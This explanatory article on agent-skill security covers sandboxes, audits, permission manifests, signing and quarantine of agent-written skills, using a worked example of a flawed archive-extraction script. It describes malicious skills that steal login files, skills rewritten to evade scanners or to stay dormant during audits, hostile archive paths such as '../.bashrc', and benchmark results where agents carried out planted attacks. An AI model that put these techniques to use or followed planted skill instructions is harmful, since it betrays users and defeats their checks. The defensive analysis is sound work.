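| `../.bashrc` | Replace Ana's startup file | Blocks it, because the file is outside the working folder |
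| `.claude/skills/extract/SKILL.md` | Add or replace a skill in the project | Blocks it, because the folder is protected |
| `report.csv` | Replace the report that Ana corrected by hand | Allows it |
| `clean.py` | Replace a program that Ana uses to clean data | Allows it |

The sandbox blocks the skill file, which the repaired script would write because the file's name contains no `..` and its destination is inside the data folder. Without the sandbox, a stranger could use an archive to plant a skill that later agents would inherit.

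The replaced `clean.py` is dangerous because Ana may later run it from her own terminal, outside the sandbox and with all her permissions. Anthropic acknowledges that any sandbox that lets an agent write to a project can let it change the project's code.

*SkillGuard* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions against a skill's manifest, has the same difficulty. It could not stop one attack in which a skill told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document, because the agent used the same file permissions as it would for ordinary editing.

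The boundary also depends on where Ana starts the agent. If she starts it in `/home/ana`, her whole home folder becomes the working folder. An archive containing `../taxes/2026.csv` could then replace a file in her tax folder without crossing the boundary.

A blocked write stops the script with an error, and Claude may then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. If Ana approves, the script will overwrite her startup file. She can turn off these retries in the settings. To catch harmful changes inside the permitted folder, she could use an overlay file system, which Anthropic suggests for reviewing an agent's work. The overlay stores changes in a separate layer, so she could see that `report.csv` and `clean.py` had changed and discard the new versions.

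A reviewer could test the skill before admitting it by running the script in a disposable home folder full of fake files and checking which files changed. A single run would expose the missing check, but only if the archive contained a file name such as `../.bashrc`.

### Runtime Skill Audit

Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, automate the choice of tests. One of their examples is a skill that organizes files and also sends every `.json` file away for "review". In an empty folder it does nothing suspicious. The test has to supply a file worth stealing, such as `auth.json`, which holds login details. The audit has four steps:

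1. **Risk profile.** A language model reads the skill, along with the findings of a static scanner, and lists the tools and sensitive data it might use. It does not yet decide whether the skill is malicious.
2. **Targeted probes.** The system writes ordinary-sounding user requests that should exercise the risky parts of the skill. It also specifies the files, fake passwords or saved memories that each request needs.
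3. **Execution.** An OpenClaw agent carries out each request in a sandbox with only that skill enabled. The system records its commands, file changes and network requests. If a run fails for a technical reason, another model tries to repair the setup, so that a crash does not count as good behavior.
4. **Judgment.** A model reads the record and decides whether the agent completed the task harmlessly, carried out a harmful action or refused one. It can also answer that the evidence is unclear.

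A skill counts as malicious even if the agent refuses to carry out the harmful part. In one case, a skill for summarizing reports contained a script that would send the agent's login file to an outside server if the input included words such as "archive". The agent read the script during the test and refused to run it. The audit correctly flagged the skill, but on the evidence of an agent reading the code rather than harmful behavior during the run.

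Lan and Xiao tested the method on 50 malicious skills, based on two earlier collections of attacks, and 50 harmless ones from OpenClaw's public skills. It caught 44 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of the harmless ones. The most accurate of six static scanners caught 35 and wrongly flagged 6. Another scanner caught 49 but flagged 45 harmless skills. Because the test included only 50 harmless skills, the method's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

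The researchers then rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds, each time keeping the version that best evaded the static scanners. One scanner caught all 20 at first and none after one round, and another caught none after two. The audit still caught 19 or 20 in every round. However, the rewriting targeted only the static scanners. An attacker who could test against the audit might write a skill that stays inactive during the audit's probes.

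The same approach might find Ana's flaw. A risk profile could include the fact that the skill writes files from an archive made by a stranger, and a probe could then supply a malicious archive. But Lan and Xiao designed the audit to find attacks and did not measure how well it finds honest mistakes.

### When the bad skill is already installed

If a malicious skill passes every check, the agent might still notice the problem while using it. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) tested this with 91 tasks in which a malicious skill was already installed and 50 in which the skills were harmless. Users always made ordinary requests, such as editing a document. Ten of the malicious tasks used real skills from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills.

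The researchers ran models both with a minimal set of tools and inside full agent products. The test environment recorded harmful actions and sent stolen data to harmless stand-ins for real servers. "Neither" in the table covers tasks in which the agent never reached the attack or the evidence was unclear.

| Model and setup | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
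| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, minimal tools | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku, minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked many attacks. It encountered far more attacks in Claude Code than with minimal tools, so the numbers it refused and the numbers that succeeded both nearly doubled. Among the attacks that either succeeded or were refused, 36% succeeded with minimal tools and 37% in Claude Code. A low number of successful attacks can therefore mean that the agent never reached the harmful step. Newer models may resist these attacks better.

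In *AgentTrap*, attacks that changed settings or connected new services succeeded especially often, since they resemble normal setup work. Many such changes happen inside a project folder, where a sandbox may allow them, though Claude Code's sandbox protects some settings files there. *AgentTrap* measured the agents' choices, so it does not show how much damage a sandbox would have prevented.

Zhuang and colleagues also scanned the same skills without running them. The best existing scanner they tried flagged 50 of the 91 malicious cases, and the malware service VirusTotal flagged none. Their own reviewer, a language model with instructions based on known and likely attacks, flagged 80 of the malicious cases and 2 of the 50 harmless ones.

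That reviewer was GPT-5.4-mini, which blocked at most two attacks as the working agent. The model could recognize most of the malicious skills when asked to look for them, but it rarely did so during a task. The figure of 80 may be optimistic, because the researchers who wrote the reviewer's instructions also built the tasks. Even so, the gap is a strong reason to review skills separately instead of relying on the working agent to notice problems.

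### What a clean test run proves

Harmful behavior in a test is strong evidence against a skill, so sandbox runs could help researchers confirm the 157 malicious marketplace skills. A clean run is much weaker evidence that a skill is safe, because harmful behavior may depend on something the test did not include. A skill programmed to do harm only in January will pass every test run in December if the test computer's clock is correct. Another might do harm only if it finds a particular company's files.

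Truong-Le and colleagues note that the evidence from their sandbox could also vary between runs of the same skill, because the agent chose which permitted actions to try. They told the agent to skip dangerous actions, which kept the test safe but meant they did not observe what those actions would do.

Suppose a harmful behavior appears in one run in 200, and each test is an independent, random sample of the skill's normal use. The chance that *n* tests all miss it is:

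*(1 − 1/200)ⁿ = 0.995ⁿ*

| Number of tests | Chance that all of them miss the behavior |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 60.6% |
| 200 | 36.7% |
| 598 | 5.0% |

If a behavior appears in 0.5% of runs, a reviewer would need 598 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If agents then used the skill 1,000 times, the behavior would appear about five times on average.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble later use. A reviewer who runs Ana's script 598 times on the same harmless archive has no chance of finding the flaw, so the choice of test can matter far more than the number of runs. A hidden trigger, such as a date or a secret word, is harder to test for unless the reviewer finds it in the code.

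A sandbox can protect files even if no one has found the trigger. If the first malicious archive arrives on the skill's thousandth use, the sandbox will still keep the script from replacing Ana's startup file, though the archive can still replace `clean.py`.

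## How can a skill's permissions be limited?

The sandbox protected Ana's startup file but let a stranger's archive replace `clean.py`, because the script could write anywhere in her project. Extracting an archive doesn't require that much access. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a program should have only the privileges it needs to do its job.

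### The confused deputy

An agent usually runs a skill with all of the agent's permissions, which is risky even if the skill isn't malicious. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

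A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Ana's extraction script is another example. The stranger who made the archive can't write to her home folder, but the script can, and it writes to whatever paths the archive's file names specify. Agents are especially prone to this because the user's request, the skill's instructions and the contents of files all reach the model as text. Any of them might lead it to use any permission it has.

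Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had described a possible remedy in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). In their design, programs hold capabilities, which are references that identify an object, such as a file, and carry the right to use it in certain ways. Unlike a file name, which anyone can type, a capability can't be forged, so a program has to receive it from something that already holds it. Hardy's user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't have given it one for the billing file because the user didn't have one.

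Similarly, Ana's agent could give the script a reference to the data folder instead of the path `/home/ana/data`. Linux can open files relative to that reference and reject any name that leads outside the folder. This protects Ana only if the script has no other way to open files, since Python's ordinary `open` function accepts any path.

### What `allowed-tools` does

The `allowed-tools` field in a skill's header pre-approves tools but does not limit the skill's permissions, despite its name. Support for the field may also vary between agents, according to the Agent Skills specification. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification heavily under-specified and cited this field as an example.

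In Claude Code, the field approves tools in advance but does not restrict which tools Claude can use. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude can use the listed tools without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill, and this approval ends with the user's next message. Every other tool remains available under the user's normal permission settings.

Suppose the header of Ana's package contains this line:

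```yaml
allowed-tools: Bash(python3 ${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/extract.py *)
```

Claude could then run the extraction script without asking Ana. The rule doesn't limit which files the script can change, so without a sandbox the flawed script could overwrite her startup file without a prompt. Broader rules are riskier. For example, a skill in Anthropic's documentation that draws a map of a project's code pre-approves `python3 *`, which covers any Python program.

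The skill's author writes this field, so a skill can grant itself broad access. Anthropic warns that Claude Code applies the field to a project's skills even during a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic advises users to review the field before running Claude Code in a repository. Organizations can make Claude Code ignore the field by accepting only centrally managed permission rules.

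Other software may ignore the field, as Anthropic's Agent SDK does. Codex ignores it too, according to AgentOps' *Codex Skill API Contract*, a third party's notes on OpenAI's agent.

Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that does remove tools while a skill is active. The restriction ends with the user's next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the model's context. The field isn't part of the open standard, so claude.ai rejects uploaded packages that contain it. The field can help an honest author prevent accidents, but a malicious author would leave it out. Users can add their own deny rules, which block a tool for every skill.

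### A permission scope for the archive skill

To protect her files, Ana needs a limit on which files the script can reach, as well as on which tools the agent can use. Suppose the supplier's March delivery is in her inbox folder, and the agent creates a new, empty folder for its contents. A suitable permission scope, in an invented notation, could be:

```yaml
skill: extract-archive
read: /home/ana/inbox/march.zip
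write: /home/ana/data/march/**
never_write: "**/.claude/**"
network: none
other_programs: none
```

The software that enforces this scope would work out where each path really leads, then block any access the scope doesn't list, except Python's access to its own files. The table shows what would happen if Ana used the original, flawed script.

| Archive | Name in the archive | Where the file would land | Response |
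|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | `report.csv` | `/home/ana/data/march/report.csv` | Allow |
| Normal | `charts/sales.png` | `/home/ana/data/march/charts/sales.png` | Allow |
| Hostile | `../../.bashrc` | `/home/ana/.bashrc` | Block |
| Hostile | `../clean.py` | `/home/ana/data/clean.py` | Block |
| Hostile | `.claude/skills/report/SKILL.md` | Inside the `march` folder | Block |
| Hostile | `report.csv`, with false figures | `/home/ana/data/march/report.csv` | Allow |

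The `never_write` rule matters because when Claude Code first reads or edits a file in a subfolder, it also loads any skills in that subfolder's `.claude/skills` folder. Without the rule, the archive could add a skill that becomes available as soon as Claude opens the March report. That skill could include its own `allowed-tools` line.

Rules about paths can't detect the false figures, but the new folder keeps them from overwriting an earlier report that Ana corrected by hand.

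The sandbox has to enforce the scope on every file operation. Checking only the agent's tool calls would miss the problem, because the command to extract `march.zip` into the `march` folder is within the scope and the dangerous file names are inside the archive. The two paths must also come from Ana's request. If text in the archive or the skill could change those paths, a stranger could set the limits.

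### Checking actions against a fixed manifest

Each entry in a *SkillGuard* manifest covers one kind of action, such as reading a file or posting data to the web, and specifies whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. An entry can also include conditions, for example that a file must be in the working folder.

Before each tool call, SkillGuard matches the call to a kind of action and looks up the rule for that kind. A shell command may involve several kinds of action, so a separate model reads the command, along with any scripts it runs, and lists the permissions they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

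The researchers tested 50 skills from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs harmless skills with versions containing a malicious instruction. They used two malicious versions of each skill, one with an instruction that blended in with the rest of the text and one with an obvious instruction. Two researchers wrote the manifests by studying the harmless versions. The test software automatically approved every permission that a manifest declared, whereas a real user might refuse some.

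Each cell in the table gives the result without SkillGuard, followed by the result with it.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded, of 50 | Obvious attacks that succeeded, of 50 | User's tasks completed | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 of 42 | 258 → 343 seconds |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 of 41 | 190 → 365 seconds |
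| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 of 41 | 338 → 193 seconds |

With SkillGuard, successful attacks across the three agents fell from 53 to 31 of 150 (35.3% to 20.7%) for the blended versions and from 55 to 27 (36.7% to 18.0%) for the obvious ones. Overall, it stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Claude Code's low numbers are partly due to its trouble finishing complicated tasks, including the malicious parts.

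The agents completed 100 of 124 legitimate tasks with SkillGuard and 108 without it. The net loss was entirely in Codex CLI, probably because some manifests left out permissions that legitimate steps needed. All of these runs contained blended attacks, so they don't directly measure how much SkillGuard would interfere with clean skills.

Token use rose 24.7% on average. The effect on time depended on how each agent reacted to a blocked action. Claude Code tended to stop, which shortened its runs, while the other two replanned or tried again.

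Many of the remaining attacks needed only permissions the manifest already declared. One malicious instruction told an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, and the skill already had permission to send email because its normal work required it. The researchers propose limiting which web addresses a skill can contact. That wouldn't stop this attack if the forwarded messages went through the same email service as legitimate ones, but limiting recipients could.

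The test also gave SkillGuard manifests written by people who knew what each skill should do, an advantage it may lack in practice. A malicious author could declare whatever permissions an attack requires, and an agent that writes a flawed skill might declare everything its code uses. The results are most relevant to a skill that someone changes after a trustworthy reviewer has approved its manifest.

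### Limits that depend on the task

A fixed manifest has to cover every task a skill might perform. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether each sensitive action fits the user's current request. One example is a real skill that records periods of focused work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also directs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect the computer's network settings and command history to send elsewhere. Sending the report would be fine if the user had requested it.

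For a sensitive action *a* and a user request *p*, their rule is:

*excessive(a, p) = not authorized(a, p) OR unnecessary(a, p)*

SkillScope applies the rule in four steps:

1. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts. A language model selects those that might exceed the skill's purpose.
2. A model writes user requests that should lead the agent to each selected action, and creates sample files if the request needs them.
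3. The system runs the skill twice for each request, once normally and once without the action. A model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the task still succeeds without it.
4. If the action is excessive, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action should happen only when the request calls for it.

The researchers labeled 200 real skills by hand, half of which contained excessive actions. SkillScope flagged 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and 6 of the 100 without. After it rewrote the 95 skills, the number of excessive actions, counted separately for each request, fell 89%, from 472 to 54. All 249 legitimate tasks still worked, compared with 144 when the researchers simply removed the actions.

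Checking all 200 skills and rewriting the flagged ones used an average of about 47,000 tokens per skill. A marketplace could do this once for each version of a skill and reuse the result.

SkillScope writes its conditions into `SKILL.md`, so they work only if the model follows them. Thirteen of the 95 skills still triggered excessive actions, in some cases because the model missed a condition among the surrounding text. The evaluation also appears to have reused the requests SkillScope derived its conditions from, so results could be worse on new requests.

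Wu and colleagues also ran SkillScope on 68,312 marketplace skills and found excessive actions in 6,590 of them (9.6%). Manual checks supported about 94% of a sample of these findings. In 5,092 of the skills, the excessive actions were only in the instructions, in 1,049 they were only in the code, and in 449 they were in both. Reviewing only the instructions would therefore probably have missed about 16% of the skills with excessive actions.

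SkillScope would be unlikely to find the flaw in Ana's script. Extracting an archive requires writing files, so writing them is authorized and necessary, and a sample archive made for the test would probably contain only ordinary file names.

### Fixed or task-dependent?

A reviewer can read a fixed manifest once, and software can enforce it without interpreting each request. Static analysis can prove that some code stays within its declared permissions. But a fixed limit has to be broad enough for every legitimate use, so an email skill that is allowed to write to anyone can also forward private messages to anyone.

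Limits based on the current task can be much narrower, but someone or something has to infer them from the request. "Deal with the supplier's delivery" could authorize extracting the archive, replying to the supplier or paying the bill. A model might guess wrong, and a malicious file might influence its guess.

The two evaluations can't show which approach works better. SkillGuard's evaluation used attacks that researchers had added to skills, while SkillScope rewrote skills after finding excessive actions in them. Wu and colleagues did not design SkillScope as a general malware detector.

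Ana's scope combines the two kinds of limit. The bans on network access, other programs and `.claude` folders are the same for every extraction, and the archive and destination come from her request. If the software misinterprets the request, it may choose the wrong folder, but it can't give the script network access.

In some unclear cases, SkillGuard's design lets the user allow an action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Approval for a session keeps the original conditions, so agreeing to one file change in the project doesn't give the skill access to the rest of the computer.

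### When acceptable skills are harmful together

Suppose Ana has a skill that reads her bank statements but can't use the network, and another that sends messages but can't read files. She asks her agent to check whether she has paid a supplier and then answer their latest email. The agent reads the statement, which puts her transactions in the model's context. If the email asks for "all recent transactions, so we can find your payment", the agent may include them in its reply.

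Neither skill has exceeded its permissions, but together they have leaked Ana's private data. A check like SkillGuard's could miss this, because it compares actions with a session-wide policy that includes the permissions of every loaded skill.

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often pairs of unmodified public skills could cause harm. For each of eight kinds of attack, such as stealing passwords or installing a backdoor, they chose 70 pairs of skills with complementary functions. An OpenClaw agent ran each of the 560 pairs with a prompt that helped it connect the two skills. The intended harm occurred in 27.9% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

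Three security scanners each passed about 98% of the skills when examining them individually. The rate is high partly because the researchers had selected skills that passed vetting, but it still shows that approving each skill doesn't guarantee that a pair is safe.

The 27.9% figure doesn't measure an ordinary user's risk, because the researchers chose the pairs for an attack and used a prompt that helped it. In another test, where the prompt contained only a harmless task, the chosen pairs caused the intended harm in 17.0% of runs, compared with 3.1% for randomly chosen pairs.

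Testing every combination in advance quickly becomes impractical. A library of 100 skills has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, even before considering the order in which an agent uses them. A limit on the whole set would instead have to track:

- which skills and permissions are available together
- what private data the agent has read, including data that an earlier session copied into notes or files
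- where the agent is about to send data
- whether the user requested the transfer or the idea came from a skill, a file or a stranger's message

The model makes private data hard to track. Once it has read Ana's bank statement, anything it writes might reveal some of its contents, even if no words match. A cautious system could require her approval for every outgoing message from then on, but this would interrupt many harmless replies.

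A separate agent could instead read the statement and return only "paid" or "not paid". Claude Code can run a skill in a separate context, but the result returns to the main conversation. To keep the transactions private, other software would have to reject any result except those two answers.

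## What does a signature prove about a skill that an agent wrote?

A reviewer's approval of a skill and a proof about its permissions each apply only to the files that were checked. A signature lets software confirm that it has those same files and that the holder of a particular key approved them.

### Hashes and signatures

Signing starts with a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a very different one. Two different files can share a hash in principle, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

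Publishing a hash next to a skill offers little protection, because anyone who can replace the skill can probably replace the hash too. A signature solves this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. For a skill package, the process can work like this:

1. The signer's software hashes every file in the folder and lists the hashes with the file names.
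2. It uses the private key to compute a signature for the list, and adds both to the package.
3. The user's software hashes the files it received and compares the results with the list.
4. It checks the signature with the public key. The check succeeds only if someone signed that exact list with the matching private key.

Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* that a successful signature check is evidence that the files have not changed since signing and that the signer controlled the private key at the time. The user still has to know whose key it is, because a stranger can create a key pair in seconds and sign a malicious skill, and the signature will match the stranger's public key.

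### Short-lived keys and public logs

Private keys are hard to manage. A signer may have to protect the same key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything in the owner's name. Sigstore, a widely used set of signing tools, replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one tied to a login:

1. The signer's program, cosign, creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming who they are.
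3. A service called Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate, which links that identity to the new public key.
4. Cosign signs the files and can then discard the private key.
5. A log called Rekor records the signature. Its design lets the service add entries but not change old ones.

The user's software checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, which shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. It also has to compare the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects. Because the log is public, people can search it for signatures that someone else made in their name.

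This design makes keys easier to manage but leaves more to configure. Kalu and colleagues studied about 3,900 GitHub discussions from five identity-based signing projects, including Sigstore, between November 2021 and November 2025. Reported problems were especially common in command-line tools, verification, and the rules for which signatures to accept. The discussions don't measure how often verification fails, since many users never report a problem. A badly written acceptance rule could make a skill library accept a valid signature from the wrong person.

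### NVIDIA's signed skills

The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, each skill folder contains a signature file, `skill.oms.sig`. By default, the signature covers everything else in the folder, including `SKILL.md`, scripts, reference documents and assets. The format, OpenSSF Model Signing, extends Sigstore-style signatures from single files to whole folders. Users check the signature against a certificate from NVIDIA.

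Strict verification fails if someone adds a file after signing, even if every signed file is unchanged. Users can turn off this check with `--ignore-unsigned-files`, but NVIDIA recommends strict verification for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files.

An extra file can change what code Ana's extraction script runs. The script imports Python's `zipfile` library, and Python looks for imports in the script's own folder before its standard library. If a stranger put a file named `zipfile.py` next to the script, Python would run the stranger's code.

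Suppose a reviewer overlooks the missing check in the original script and signs Ana's package. The table shows how later events would affect verification.

| What happens after signing | Result of strict verification |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Passes |
| Someone adds a line that uploads Ana's files | Fails |
| Someone puts `zipfile.py` next to the script | Fails, though it would pass if the user ignored unsigned files |
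| Ana adds the missing check | Fails until someone signs the new version |
| A stranger sends an archive containing `../.bashrc` | Passes |

The flawed script has a valid signature, but the repaired one doesn't. The malicious archive doesn't affect this result because it is an input to the skill, not part of the package.

NVIDIA states that a signature proves only that the released skill is the one that someone signed, not that it is safe. In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, signing comes after a security scan, a check for duplicates, a test of whether the skill improves an agent's work, and a written description of the skill's purpose, owner and risks. A signed skill may still have known problems, because a team can record why it accepted a high-risk finding instead of fixing it. By default, the signature also covers some files that the scan leaves out, such as evaluation files.

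Ana's script could do well in the usefulness test if all the test archives were ordinary. NVIDIA asks reviewers whether a skill's description matches what its programs do, which might expose the flaw. The description "extract an archive into a folder" doesn't match a script that can write outside that folder, but the reviewer has to notice that the script can do this.

A signature doesn't help if the agent's software doesn't check what it installs. According to *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by the security company AIR, four coding agents did not confirm that the plugins they installed (add-ons that can include skills) matched the approved version. Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 fixed the problem. As of September 27, GitHub Copilot had no reported fix, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI for most users instead of patching it (Digital Matters, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026).

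### Who should sign?

NVIDIA can sign a skill as its publisher. When an agent writes a skill for its own library, the signing key could belong to the agent, to its runtime (the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls), or to a curator (a separate person or system that decides what enters the library).

| Key holder | What a valid signature would attest | What it would leave open |
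|---|---|---|
| Agent | Something with access to the agent's key signed these files | Whether malicious text or code caused the signing |
| Runtime | The runtime recorded these files as the output of a particular session | Whether the record is complete and the code is safe |
| Curator | The curator approved these exact files for the library | Whether the curator was right |

A signature offers the least assurance when the agent holds the key. If the agent copied malicious code into a new skill, it would sign that skill like any other. Malicious code running with the agent's permissions could also sign files itself or steal the key. The signature would still reveal changes made by someone without access to the key.

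Short-lived keys don't solve this problem. If the agent can use Ana's login, it can get a new certificate whenever it needs one, and the certificate will carry Ana's name even if she has never seen the code. Identity providers can also authenticate programs, so the agent could have its own identity, which would at least show that a person hadn't signed.

The runtime can keep its key where the agent can't reach it and can attest to where a skill came from. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record that links a saved change in a software project to the agent sessions that produced it. The record contains hashes of the session logs and can list the models, tools, documents and human reviewers involved. A similar record for Ana's skill could show a reviewer that the agent had tried the script on only one harmless archive.

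Kainan and Hershman caution that a valid signature does not show that the claims in a record are true or complete. For example, the runtime might miss an event. Signing also does not stop someone from deleting a record, so their design holds back a release if its evidence is missing. They describe the system's components but do not report using it in practice.

Only a curator's signature represents a decision to let other agents use the skill, so an admission gate should require that signature. The runtime's signed record is still useful evidence for the curator, and a package can carry both signatures.

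### When an agent copies a signed skill

Suppose a curator approves the repaired extraction script, and an agent later copies its code into a skill that restores backups to `/home/ana`. The new package has different files, so the old signature doesn't cover it. The old review doesn't cover it either, because the code now writes to a different folder. The copied check still keeps every file inside the chosen folder, but that folder is now Ana's home folder, where an archive containing a file named `.bashrc` could replace her startup file.

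The new skill therefore needs its own review and a record of its sources. If the curator later finds a flaw in the extraction script, they can use that record to find other skills that may contain it. Searching by name is unreliable because agents rename what they copy. Wu and colleagues tested a blocklist containing the names of all the planted skills and their helper functions, and it flagged none of the 275 infected skills that agents had written.

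The runtime should make this record, because an agent may not report its sources accurately. It could save the hash of every skill the agent had in view while writing. Most of those skills may not have influenced the new one, but Wu and colleagues' setup had only five per task, far fewer to search than a whole library. Tracing a flaw through several generations of copies would require a record for each copy.

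### The signed quarantine gate

Wu and colleagues propose a library with two levels. Agents can retrieve skills only from the indexed level, where every skill has a curator's signature. The skills that agents write go into a quarantine level, which the search never returns. Their theorem states that an infected skill written by an agent has a negligible chance of reaching a later task, whichever model the agent uses and however the attacker designed the original. It rests on five premises:

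1. The search returns a skill only if it has a valid curator signature and an entry in the curator's admission log. Nobody can edit or remove old entries, and each entry refers to one particular stored copy.
2. The agent can't use the curator's private key, add to the log or induce the curator to sign a skill that an agent wrote.
3. Agent-written skills stay in quarantine for the whole period that the theorem covers.
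4. Any malicious skill already in the indexed level got there by some means outside the theorem, such as a curator's mistake.
5. The search is the only way for a skill in the library to reach the model. Error messages, memory summaries and old prompts must not reveal quarantined skills.

The proof covers the ways an infected skill could get past the search. The search ignores any skill without a valid signature, and if the signature scheme is secure, the agent has only a negligible chance of forging one. The agent could make an exact copy of an approved skill, including its signature, but the log entry would still refer to the original, so the search wouldn't return the copy.

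In the formula for how an infection spreads, *ρ = c × q × φ*, the gate makes the reach *q* almost zero, so *ρ* is almost zero too. Wu and colleagues also tried to lower the copying rate *c* by telling the agent to treat commands in retrieved code as untrusted and not to copy unnecessary parts. This cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection rate from 41.8% to 0.7%, but vaguer warnings left it at about 30%. The method therefore depends on the wording and on the model following the instruction, whereas the gate works even if the model copies everything it reads.

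The last premise may be the hardest to satisfy with current agents. Coding agents can usually open files directly, so a quarantine folder inside the project would not stop them from reading the skills in it. The quarantined files must be stored where the agent can't read them, and any notes it keeps between sessions must not contain the same code.

The gate also doesn't prevent the first compromise. If a curator signs a malicious skill by mistake, an agent can retrieve it, copy its code and run the copy, all within one task. Wu and colleagues saw a similar problem with a filter that rejected infected skills when the agent tried to save them. No infected skills entered the library, but the harmful code had already run and contacted the test server in 49 of 153 tasks.

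New tasks can keep copying the malicious skill as long as it stays in the indexed level. The gate only stops the copies from adding to the spread. Once someone removes the original, the infection ends, whereas without the gate it continued after removal in three of the six models.

If a script contains an honest mistake, as Ana's does, the gate would keep later sessions from inheriting the code until a curator had examined it. It would not protect the session that wrote the script, or stop a model that habitually omits the check from doing so again.

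### Curator error and workload

The library is meant to let agents build on earlier work, which they couldn't do if agent-written skills never left quarantine. In practice, a curator would review some of these skills and move the good ones to the indexed level. Wu and colleagues note that safety would then depend on the curator's error rate, which they did not analyze.

Their formula allows a rough estimate. If a curator wrongly approves a share *m* of the infected skills, the expected spread becomes:

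*ρ with review = m × c × q × φ*

For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the model with the most persistent infection, *c × q × φ* was about 7.3. A curator who missed 10% of infected skills would lower *ρ* to 0.73, and the infection should die out, but one who missed 20% would leave *ρ* at about 1.5, and the infection should grow. The formula greatly overestimated the growth that Wu and colleagues observed, so a less accurate curator might also be enough to stop the infection.

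But this estimate assumes that the curator catches or misses each infected skill independently. Copies contain much the same code, so a curator who misses one will probably miss others. Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security flaws, caught 85% of the infected skills that agents had written, but only 7% after the researchers made a small change to how the harmful code sent its data.

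Human curators can also miss a whole class of flaw. In the experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, most reviewers missed the unchecked quantity.

Reviewing every skill by hand would take a lot of time, but much of it may be unnecessary. NVIDIA's checks for duplicates and usefulness could filter out many skills before a person looks at them. A curator can also leave a skill in quarantine until someone needs it, but agents will have to solve the same problem again in the meantime.

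A language model could do the reviews much faster, but it would have to read comments and instructions that the agent wrote or copied. If that text could influence the model's verdict, an agent could get the curator to sign an infected skill, and the theorem would no longer apply.

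## When should inherited skills be checked, and who must control the checks?

A signature covers only the files that a curator reviewed, but a skill can be changed or put to a new use long after the review. *SoK* describes a skill's life as a cycle, because a skill that performs poorly goes back for revision. Each revision can introduce new faults.

Suppose a curator admits the repaired version of Ana's extraction script under the name `extract-archive`. The table follows the skill from the session in which it was written to its removal.

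| Point | What can change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The code, if the agent copies from another skill or leaves out a step | The new files and a record of what the agent read while writing them |
| Admission | The permissions, which someone now has to set, and the files, if the agent edits them after the review | Whether the library holds exactly the reviewed files and fixed versions of the code they import |
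| Retrieval | The task, the folder and the software installed on the computer | The signature, and whether the task fits the permission scope |
| Revision | The code, the description or the requested permissions | The whole new version, before a later session can retrieve it |
| Removal | Skills that call it stop working, but copies of it still run | Its callers, its copies and anything it installed |

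Checks at retrieval are easy to neglect because the skill's files may be unchanged. But an agent could extract an archive into a folder of finished work, or run the skill with a newer version of a library it imports, and the signature would still be valid. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that research on skill libraries tends to leave implicit whether a skill is still authorized to run and whether anyone has tested it under current conditions.

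A revision needs a new review even if it changes only the description, because the description determines which tasks agents retrieve the skill for. Wu and colleagues tailored the names and descriptions of their planted skills to particular kinds of task without changing the code. On matching tasks, agents copied the planted code 35.3% to 63.5% of the time, compared with 20.3% to 41.8% for general descriptions on the full set of tasks.

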